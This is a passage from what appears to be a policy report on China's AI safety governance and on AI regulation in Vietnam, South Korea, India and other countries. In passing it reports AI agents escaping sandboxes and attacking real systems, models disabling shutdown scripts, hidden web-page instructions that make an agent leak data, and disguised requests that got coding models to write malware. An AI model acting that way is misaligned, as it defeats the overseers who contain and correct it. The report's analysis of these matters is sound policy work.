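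The framework matters more as a preview of later rules. The Carnegie Endowment read version 2.0 as a non-binding text that could show which technical standards, and possibly regulations, would come next. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence while it holds back from issuing new binding rules.

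A 90-page TC260 report on AI agents identifies 11 threats and sorts them by what an agent does (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the report deals mostly with near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

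This work sped up after OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly in China early in 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. In mid-March the national cyber emergency team warned of hidden instructions on web pages that make the agent leak data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a practice guide for installing, running and removing the software, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The response took weeks and needed no new law, but it dealt with ordinary security flaws. An agent that resists shutdown would be a much harder problem.

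### Thresholds and company promises

In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the Chinese document closest to the safety policies of Western AI companies. They propose that developers of the most capable models set two kinds of threshold for dangers such as cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. If a model crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. If it crosses a "red line", the risk is intolerable and the developer should suspend development or release.

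Nobody enforces these lines. Shanghai AI Lab tested recent models against them that summer and found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

The thresholds could enter official rules through Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who has chaired TC260's new AI safety working group since March 2026. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks. The priorities TC260 published four days later were more practical. They included agents, guardrails, companion chatbots, personal data and the grading of AI applications, but not red lines.

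Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), signed a pledge that proposed a system for testing models during development. In February 2026, 13 companies signed commitments on agent safety through the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that also runs security tests. Companies that break these commitments may damage their reputation with partners, but they do not lose their filing numbers for it.

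Some companies have since acted more cautiously than the rules require. Concordia AI reported in autumn 2026 that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. The pledges may have prompted these steps, but seeing rival models misbehave that summer would also have given the companies sufficient reason to act.

### What Chinese tests have found

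CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has published the most detailed official figures. In November 2025 it reported testing 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI to see whether they made mistakes and whether they would help with an attack. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

The models were least resistant to requests to write new malicious code from a description. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When the testers disguised their requests with more advanced tricks, the models refused fewer than 40% of them. The models resisted 53.7% of the time when asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

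These results contrast sharply with the 95% refusal rate that a chatbot needs for filing, but CAICT's testers were trying to get round the safeguards, and the filing questions are not designed to do that. The sample was also small compared with the number of models in China. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models. CAICT usually withholds the names of models when it publishes results, so customers may not learn which ones to avoid.

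In February 2026 CAICT expanded the planned scope of its tests with AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains, as well as tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. The first results covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI pointed out that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, with no date for the rest.

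In late 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported testing seven leading AI models on PACEbench, their set of simulated networks with several machines and real defences. The models managed some simple break-ins, but none got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) at the UK AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions about it.

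Concordia AI runs the main non-governmental tests. On its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, started in late 2025, it measures what a model could do in a dangerous field and how well its safeguards work, and combines the two in a risk index. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

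An index of this kind can rise because models are more capable or because their safeguards are worse, and a new version of the platform may also measure things differently. So the jump does not mean that models became several times more dangerous in a few months, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese researchers consider these risks remote. Concordia AI has an interest in drawing attention to the risks, because it helped write the thresholds and its reputation depends on this subject. The filing procedure does not include its tests or CAICT's.

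### How the official position moved

Loss of control has been in TC260's framework since 2024, but for some time officials treated it as a distant possibility. CAICT explained why in its November 2025 report on AI safety. It proposed ranking risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. CAICT ranked data leaks from customer-service chatbots as a medium priority because they do limited damage but happen often. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) would do enormous damage, but CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It ranked this risk medium-to-low and recommended long-term monitoring.

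Progress varied among other state bodies. That same month, in a white paper on arms control, the central government called the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals an increasingly prominent danger, but it did not mention AI in the sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, went further and proposed an international emergency procedure that could halt experiments and the release of models. However, according to Concordia AI, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

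In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time. One of the four points in his opening speech was to "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability"; the others concerned openness, respect between civilisations and global governance. TC260's September framework opens with a sentence taken word for word from the speech and adopts Xi's point on risk as a guiding principle.

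Officials spoke more specifically that autumn. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Two weeks later, asked about warnings from American researchers, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said countries should strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

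On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article under the name Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance", 2026) argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

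Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and others regard the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Qing Yuan recommends better monitoring tools, laws, early warning and emergency response, with room for companies to experiment, but does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan also recommends that international cooperation start with topics that are not politically sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a realistic way to build trust between rivals, but it delays cooperation on the danger that Qing Yuan describes as the gravest.

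In the essay, Qing Yuan also blames poor cooperation on "certain countries", accusing them of using export controls to split the AI industry and of forming small clubs outside the UN. Other official voices use the risk debate to criticize the United States more directly. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* accused leading American companies of exploiting talk of AI risk to keep competitors out, though it accepted that the risks were real.

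CAICT answers to the industry ministry, TC260 works with the CAC, and *Qiushi* belongs to the Party, so the sequence does not show one institution changing its view. However, CAICT had ranked loss of control lower because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. After the escapes of summer 2026, the same method would probably rank it higher.

### Two readings of *anquan*

Some Western researchers see these developments as convergence. Before most of this happened, Sheehan argued that the Chinese term for AI safety, *anquan*, had begun to include international concerns about existential risk. His colleague Scott Singer found a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers in the December 2024 pledge. Tse says experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

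Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, objected in 2025 that the shared vocabulary is misleading. In the filing standard, *anquan* refers first to the Party's political security, and ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had helped write it. Colville concludes that the signatories probably meant much the same thing by "safety" in both documents.

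He also looked at sample questions that a key body in drafting the standard had helped to create, and that their sellers marketed as a supplement to it. These treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of extremism. He then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government initiatives.

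The answers of three models to a handful of questions are enough to show that censorship shapes what these systems say, but not whether the companies also test for dangerous capabilities. Colville's deeper worry is that censorship is itself a catastrophic risk. He cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who includes among such risks the power that AI could give authoritarian governments to manipulate information. On this view, a well-run filing system increases one danger even if it reduces others.

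TC260 is interested in whether models disable their own shutdown scripts, and CAICT has measured how often coding assistants help write malware. Neither is useful for censorship, so both are hard to explain unless some officials share the Western concern about catastrophic risks. Diplomacy may explain some of the language, since the latest framework came out shortly before Xi met President Trump in Washington. But it does not explain the 2024 version, or technical reports that foreign diplomats are unlikely to read.

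However, the tests a company must pass to open a chatbot concentrate on political content, which suggests that Chinese officials do not rank catastrophic risks as Western safety researchers do. CAICT itself observed that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at whether a model complies with the country's laws, policies and values. The gap between Chinese and Western priorities is therefore wider in the binding rules than in the guidance.

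OhmyNews compared version 3.0 with the risks under discussion in the US Congress and found that it includes every catastrophic risk on the American side. It also adds others, such as threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and supply disruption from foreign export controls. An appendix on trustworthy AI mentions a right not to be forced to take sides. The list uses *anquan* to cover rogue agents, forbidden opinions and blocked chip shipments, so it can support both readings. A foreign official who signs a joint statement on "AI safety" with China would need to ask which of these the statement covers.

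The mandatory standard for agents could be better evidence of how China handles catastrophic AI risks than another speech. If it lets regulators keep an agent off the market for resisting shutdown, failing a loss-of-control test will for the first time have the kind of consequence that failing a political test has had since 2023. A final text that covered only data leaks and forbidden content would strengthen Colville's case.

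## State oversight in other countries and what they borrowed from China

If the Hangzhou start-up took its chatbot abroad, officials' powers over it would vary widely by country. In Vietnam it would have to notify a ministry before launching. In South Korea it would have to tell users they were dealing with AI, but the ministry in charge has promised to impose almost no fines during 2026. In Abu Dhabi its most important government contact might be an investor or a customer. In India it might have needed the government's explicit permission to launch during the first half of March 2024.

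### Vietnam

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026 and was the first comprehensive AI law to come into force in Southeast Asia (Le, 2026, *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*). Under Article 10, a provider (anyone who offers an AI system under their own name) first grades its own system as high, medium or low risk (VGP, 2026, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, the government news portal's English translation). High-risk systems can seriously harm people's lives, health or rights, or the interests of the state. Medium-risk systems can mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, which probably covers most chatbots.

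The provider of a medium- or high-risk system must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national portal before putting the system into service. Article 10 does not require the provider to wait for a reply. The ministry does not test the chatbot, and the law has nothing like the bank of test questions in the Chinese filing standard.

High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which verifies that the provider manages risks, controls the quality of its data, keeps records and lets people intervene. The prime minister decides which systems this covers. MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts 46, of which 31 are in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation. The full list is in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial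 Intelligence Systems* (2026). Providers may assess most of the listed systems themselves. Those that need an outside certifier include robots that treat patients without a health worker confirming each adjustment, and systems that classify people by ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to those people.

Many entries on Vietnam's high-risk list apply only if no person reviews the result. A bank's program that approves large loans by itself is high-risk, but one that gives a score to a credit officer, who then decides, is not. According to the lawyers Dang and Le in *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system*, a decree excludes systems subject to "substantive, independent" human review before a decision takes effect. A company can therefore avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer. Whether that protects borrowers depends on whether the reviewer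 ever decides against the program's score, and an inspector would have to check the bank's records to find out.

Officials have most of their power after a system launches. They can inspect high-risk systems periodically, demand logs and training data, and order a provider to reclassify, suspend or recall a system. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, according to MLex (2026). Violators face administrative penalties or prosecution, but Article 29 leaves the details of the administrative penalties to the government. For the wider digital technology industry, the ministry has proposed a ceiling of 200 million dong (less than $8,000) for organisations, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Digital technology violators might face fines of up to VND 200 million*. A suspension would matter far more to a large foreign company than a fine of that size.

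Article 29 also makes the organisation that uses a high-risk system strictly liable, so it must pay for any damage even if it followed all the rules, but it can then seek reimbursement from the provider. Vietnam's legislators dropped a proposed independent national AI committee and centralised oversight under the government, as VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* reports.

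The law also has a political side. Article 7 bans making or spreading false content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. Two lawyers quoted by Le say the bans are intentionally broad, to give local authorities room to interpret them. In December 2025 a Vietnamese court sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa in absentia to 17 years in prison for content opposing the state. The indictment cited deepfakes of Party leaders. The prosecution came before the AI law took effect, and under that law a company that failed to label such a deepfake could also be liable.

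By December 2026 almost nobody could judge how Vietnam's system worked in practice. The high-risk list took effect on 15 August, and providers of listed systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if a system was already running in healthcare, education or finance. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* also found it unclear which organisations the authorities had licensed to carry out the outside assessments.

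### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, safety duties for very powerful AI, and transparency for generative AI (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026). A system in any of ten fields counts as high-impact if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, English translation by CSET, 2025). The fields range from drinking water and nuclear plants to hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add more by decree.

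South Korea's duties for very powerful AI systems address the gap left by China's filing standard. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the threshold at 10^26 operations of training computation. Companies whose systems exceed it must themselves identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the science minister, according to a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan. Jie reports that South Korea was the first country to set formal safety requirements of this kind, although the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

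The Ministry of Science and ICT can order a company to correct a violation and can suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It can also fine a company up to 30 million won (about $21,000) for failing to tell users about AI, refusing an inspection or disobeying an order. A foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea if its annual revenue exceeds one trillion won, among other thresholds. The maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue. Because the fine for disobeying an order is so small, the ministry depends heavily on companies wanting to stay on good terms with it.

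The ministry has chosen to use little of this power during 2026. The US International Trade Administration reports that investigations and fines will generally wait for at least a year except in exceptional cases. AlgeriaTech argues that this grace period applies only to fines, and that the ministry can still investigate and order suspensions. Both accounts can be correct if the ministry has these powers in law but officials have promised to use them sparingly. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) calls the style "minimal enforcement" and reports that the ministry puts industrial growth ahead of punishing companies.

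Companies still argue about whom the act covers. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications (김동원, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, "How far does high-impact AI extend?"). The act regulates those who "provide" AI. The bank could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it need not tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who do not know about the AI can hardly contest its decision. Kang asked the government to rule out that reading, but did not claim that such banks are exempt. Companies are also unsure whether setting insurance premiums or trading shares automatically counts as high-impact.

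At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, argued that the act does too little to divide responsibility between the developer of an AI agent and the company that runs it. But he also warned against adding rules before assessing their social and economic effects. The government seems to share his caution. On 6 November its AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김동원's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("AI legislation: amending existing laws comes first"). Defence and security, which the act excludes, will get separate legislation.

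### Kazakhstan, the Emirates and India

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans uses such as social scoring and covert manipulation, and requires labels on synthetic content. Owners of high-risk systems must manage the risks and keep documentation. A ministry for AI and digital development, which Tokayev had created that autumn, oversees the law, and violators face administrative fines. The risk grades and bans resemble those in the EU's AI Act. Companies do not need a filing number to launch a chatbot, so officials act mainly after release, as they do in South Korea.

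The United Arab Emirates has no general AI law, but its government influences AI through policy, investment and purchasing. In January 2024, Abu Dhabi set up a council to steer its AI policy and investment. Two months later it created MGX, an investment company whose founding partners were the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs the council, MGX and G42. The Abu Dhabi government also buys AI on a large scale for its own use. Cheng and Lim found the same three roles (regulator, investor and buyer) in China, where a separate internet regulator also checks chatbots.

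A company in Abu Dhabi therefore has to meet the conditions its owner or customer sets, or risk losing capital or a contract. These conditions may be strict, but they are in contracts and shareholder agreements that outsiders cannot read. Some places do have formal rules. Since 2023, for instance, Dubai's international financial centre has regulated AI that processes personal data, under its own data protection commissioner.

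India came closest to requiring a licence for AI models. On 1 March 2024 its IT ministry advised online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were still "under-tested" or unreliable. A week earlier, a minister had said that the Google Gemini chatbot's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist broke Indian law. After start-ups and investors protested, the minister said the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the request for permission but kept the one for labels. The advisory's legal force was doubtful, so the main threat to platforms was losing their legal protection for content posted by users. In November 2025 the government published guidelines that relied on existing laws, and said it saw no need for a separate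 AI law.

### Drafts in Kenya and Nigeria

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers among the countries they studied. As Nigerian officials described it in late 2025, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would require providers of high-risk AI to submit yearly impact assessments. Regulators could suspend an unsafe system and fine a provider up to 10 million naira or 2% of its Nigerian revenue. Because a percentage-based fine grows with revenue, it can penalize a large company more heavily than South Korea's fixed maximum.

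Such a fine is harder to collect from a company on another continent. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* summarises a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with officials from 12 African countries. It finds that governments have few ways to influence AI that companies develop and operate abroad, though they can tax local revenue and set conditions for entering the market. It also advises governments with little regulatory capacity to consider strengthening enforcement of existing data protection and consumer laws before setting up new institutions.

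### Which of these are state oversight

| Regime | Trigger | Duty | Regulator | Sanction | State oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Medium- or high-risk system enters service | Notify the ministry; assess high-risk systems | Ministry of Science and Technology | Suspension, recall, penalties, prosecution | Yes, though largely untested |
| South Korea | High-impact, very powerful or generative AI | Manage risks, inform users | Ministry of Science and ICT | Suspension, fines up to 30 million won | Partly, after launch |
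| Kazakhstan | High-risk system or synthetic content | Manage risks, label content | AI and digital development ministry | Administrative fines | Partly, after launch |
| UAE | State investment or purchase | Terms set by owner or buyer | No single AI regulator | Loss of capital or contract | No, control through ownership |
| India, 1–15 March 2024 | "Under-tested" model offered to users | Obtain permission | IT ministry | Threat to legal protection | On paper, for two weeks |
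| Nigeria (draft) | High-risk system | Yearly impact assessment | National regulators | Suspension, percentage fines | Yes, if adopted |

Vietnam is the only country in the table that clearly fits the label today, because its officials register systems before launch and can order changes afterwards without going to court. However, the provider grades its own system's risk, and either the provider or a private assessor does most of the checking. South Korea's regulators can intervene, but they lack the routine contact with companies that makes Chinese regulators so hard to avoid. A competitor of G42 with no state investor or state customer may face fewer AI rules in the Emirates than in Seoul, although the Emirates look from outside like the most state-directed case.

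The table also shows how unusual China remains. *Global AI Governance Frameworks*, aisafetyhk's overview for Hong Kong readers, finds that most Asia-Pacific governments prefer voluntary guidelines and sector-specific rules. It counts China, South Korea and Vietnam as exceptions that are moving towards stricter requirements.

### Where the legal text comes from

Vietnam's AI law follows European and Korean models rather than China's, although Vietnam is a one-party socialist state that borders China. Many of the law's concepts come from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. A Vietnamese official told reporters that the law offers more safety than South Korea's and promotes development as strongly as Japan's, according to Le.

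The definitions in Vietnam's AI law closely resemble those in South Korean and EU law. Article 3 describes artificial intelligence as the electronic execution of human abilities, and lists learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding of language. Article 2 of the Korean act lists the same five in the same order. Vietnam's definition of an AI system follows the EU's almost phrase by phrase, from the "explicit or implicit objectives" to the "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that a system produces. The EU took much of that wording from the OECD, which helps to explain why it appears in so many laws.

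Vietnam's law omits the distinctive parts of the Chinese rules. It does not single out services that can sway public opinion, require apps to show a filing number, or require companies to write questions that a chatbot must refuse. Article 4 refers to the "cultural values of Viet Nam" where the Chinese measures refer to core socialist values. Both countries prefer broad bans on content that threatens the state, but Vietnam was prosecuting such content under its own laws before it regulated AI.

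Vietnam changed what it borrowed from the EU. The EU's high-risk category includes AI that employers use in hiring, but hiring is not among the six sectors on Vietnam's list. The EU also prohibits using biometric data to deduce a person's race or religion, while Vietnam lets officials use systems that classify people by ethnicity or religion once an outside body has certified the systems. Cameras that identify people in real time at transport hubs, with no officer checking the match before enforcement, need only an assessment by their provider. Vietnam's police and courts can use a law modeled on the EU's for purposes that EU legislators meant to restrict.

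### Equipment, training and standards

China has done much more to export equipment than legal text. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how Beijing long relied on the Digital Silk Road, its programme for building digital infrastructure abroad, to spread 5G networks and facial recognition systems. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, now holds critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. In Tunisia, for example, it is partnering with the El-Khawarizmi Computing Center to build cloud infrastructure, according to the OECD's overview. Basu attributes the appeal of Chinese equipment largely to its price and ease of installation.

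A government that depends on a Chinese supplier for its data centres may be reluctant to anger Beijing, and Basu mentions allegations that suppliers have left back doors for espionage. But buying Chinese equipment does not commit a government to any AI rule. Tunisia can use Huawei's servers and still apply its own data protection law. To show that buying Chinese equipment leads countries to adopt Chinese-style regulation, researchers would need to compare the laws of countries that bought it with those of similar countries that did not. Neither Basu nor the OECD makes this comparison.

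Like the evidence above, the evidence on training shows what China supplies, but nobody has published a study that follows the trainees home and checks whether they drafted different rules. China runs workshops and seminars for officials from developing countries, and Basu names two centres through which it cooperates on AI, one with the BRICS group of large emerging economies and one with Laos. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization also offers training. Trainees may come for the technical skills and ignore the politics. Officials from poorer countries often attend courses from several donors, and the Nairobi workshop that the OECD reported on had French and British funding.

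Basu's stronger point about training is that the United States has stopped offering it. The Trump administration has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and withdrawn from bodies such as the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which worked on building cyber capacity. If Chinese courses become the only ones available, their content will matter more.

Technical standards could be the most effective path for Chinese influence, because companies often follow them without any new law. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warn that the spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and adapt) risks entrenching Chinese standards. Developers who build on Alibaba's models do adopt its file formats and software tools, but that is a commercial advantage and different from adopting TC260's rules on what a chatbot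 may say. None of the regimes in the table uses TC260's tests. In South Korea, according to NYCU's summary, companies hope the ministry will consider risk management standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission for the largest systems. China helps write those standards too, alongside many other countries.

### Filters inside exported models

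The most direct evidence of Chinese influence concerns the models themselves. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, Wang (2026) argues that the information controls in Chinese models remain when the models are used abroad. A company that trains a model to avoid certain answers for the Chinese market often releases the same model for download, and developers elsewhere adopt it because it is cheap. Wang cites a Chinese newspaper's estimate that Chinese models accounted for more than half of the tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) used worldwide in February 2026. The figure is rough because nobody can count the tokens that companies process on their own machines, but Chinese models are clearly in heavy use.

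Wang's clearest case is a local-language chatbot in Uganda, built by further training Alibaba's Qwen-3 model. The China Media Project found that it repeated Beijing's preferred views of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The second result is puzzling, since Chinese regulators have no reason to protect Ugandan politicians. Qwen-3 may have learned to be cautious about governments in general, or the chatbot may have picked up the habit from local training data. If the first explanation is right, the filters could make a model deferential to any government, which would do more harm abroad than censoring a few Chinese topics.

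The China Media Project found that some firms that deployed a DeepSeek model outside China tried to remove its bias, sometimes without success, and others did not try. A developer who downloads only the model does not get the keyword lists that a Chinese provider runs alongside it, but refusals trained into the model are harder to remove.

Chinese filters can reach users abroad without their government's agreement. Uganda has not adopted Chinese filing, and no Ugandan official checks the chatbot's answers against Chinese standards. The filters spread when developers looking for a cheap model choose one that contains them. This is an example of Chinese regulation affecting people outside China, rather than of another country adopting China's approach. To detect the filters, a regulator in Kampala would need to test the chatbot, which most of the laws described above leave to the provider.

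### How far China exports its approach

Wong and Fedasiuk believe that Beijing's approach to AI governance is already spreading. They expect its "continued diffusion" to lower barriers for Chinese companies that sell AI abroad, and to raise costs and create political dilemmas for American ones. Wang finds that China's plans for AI and its cooperation agreements both emphasize sovereignty, security and state-to-state cooperation, and make few commitments on free expression. In her view, these texts help make broad government discretion seem normal.

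Basu agrees that China wants other countries to adopt its norms, but he is much less convinced that they are doing so. He starts with the internet. From the 1990s, American diplomats promoted open information flows and a role for companies and civil society in governing it. China built its Great Firewall, which censors foreign websites, and at first few other countries wanted one. Since then, governments as different as those of Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia have used shutdowns, blocking or surveillance to control information online. Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics rather than simple imitation of China.

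India's 2024 advisory and a 2026 proposal in Vietnam fit his account well, and they show that governments do not need a Chinese model to control speech. An embarrassing answer about the prime minister prompted the Indian advisory, and Indian start-ups got its permission requirement withdrawn within two weeks. In May 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security proposed heavier penalties for false content made with AI, as Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reports. The ministry was acting within a cybersecurity system that it already ran.

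Basu's essay is short, though, and he gives examples but no measurements. A government that decides to censor for its own reasons may still buy the tools from Chinese companies and have Chinese diplomats defend the decision. Basu allows for this when he writes that the spread of controls gives authoritarian states an opening to challenge the liberal internet. China's example may also make such controls look respectable, which would not show up in the text of a law.

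Basu's strongest evidence is that developing countries buy Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars but have not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic programme for AI. He expects them to keep dealing with China, the EU and the United States at once, and he finds that many also value human rights safeguards. The laws in the table support him against the broader claim that Beijing's regulatory approach is spreading quickly. If it were, one would expect at least one of these countries to have copied China's procedure for filing chatbots, but none has. The evidence better supports Wong and Fedasiuk on markets, where Chinese models have spread quickly, and Wang on filters.

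### The pull of EU law

Bradford, whose three models of regulation appear at the start, also coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence over rules elsewhere. Governments may copy EU law, as Vietnam did, or companies may apply EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, led companies to apply its rules worldwide. According to Schwab and colleagues, companies rebuilt their data storage and consent systems to meet European standards, and then had no economic reason to maintain a weaker system elsewhere.

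A writer named Christoph argues that a company can sell an identical AI model everywhere and change only the paperwork. It can give European customers full risk assessments and disclosures, and give customers elsewhere the minimum that local law demands. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with training the model, which the company has already paid for. If he is right, much of the EU's AI Act will affect only Europe. The exception is the most advanced general-purpose models, where rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself.

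Another author, Iradukunda, bases a reply on that exception. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show they comply with the act, applies its safety measures to the model, not to the products built from it. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon is unlikely to train another without that safeguard to sell in Brazil. Because customising models for each market is costly, the code would then become a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

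Both arguments can be right about different rules. A foreign company can prepare Vietnam's notification and dossier separately, and Article 14 does not require providers to reveal source code or parameters, so the company could comply without changing its model. The same is true of South Korea's notices to users. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities is different, and Schwab and colleagues found that no country in their sample outside the EU imposes one on developers in binding law. The rules that countries have copied from Europe are therefore mostly ones that companies can satisfy separately in each market.

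The reply is weaker for safeguards that a developer puts in filters around the model, because the developer can switch those off for particular customers or countries. Signing the code is also voluntary. The political analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, says that enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile and that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the act. He thinks regulating technology beyond one's borders used to work because few people paid attention, whereas AI now attracts a lot of attention.

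Companies can drop China's filing numbers, dossiers and keyword lists from products they sell abroad, but trained refusals remain because retraining a model costs money. Regulating training would therefore be the best way for officials in Brussels to get developers worldwide to adopt a safeguard, or for officials in Beijing to get chatbots abroad to avoid a topic. Chinese officials already regulate training for political content, through the filing standard's rules on training data and on the model's raw answers. The EU's code does so for catastrophic risks, but only for the companies that have signed it.

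## What comparisons of national AI rules find

Statements such as "most AI rules are not binding" or "China regulates from the top down" usually rest on studies that sort the rules of several countries into the same categories. Such studies published between 2024 and 2026 cover the large powers, four international organisations, and twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer of their own. They agree on much of what governments have written down, but contain very little evidence about what officials do in practice.

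### How researchers build a comparison

A researcher comparing national AI rules first chooses the unit to label, which can be a country's whole approach to AI, a single document, or a single provision such as one article of a law. The researcher then needs a codebook, which lists the questions to ask of each unit, the permitted answers and the rules for borderline cases. The questions might include whether the text creates a legal duty and who has to carry it out. The researcher reads the texts, records the answers (called coding) and counts the results.

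Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI provision by provision, revising their codebook through fourteen major versions as new questions came up. They used an eight-step test to decide which documents to include. The Council of Europe's convention on AI failed because it covers AI in general, not the particular risks of general-purpose models. When they finished searching a country and found no rule in an area, they recorded an absence. They ended with 382 provisions and 205 absences. An absence means that a predefined search found nothing, so a better-funded team might still find a rule.

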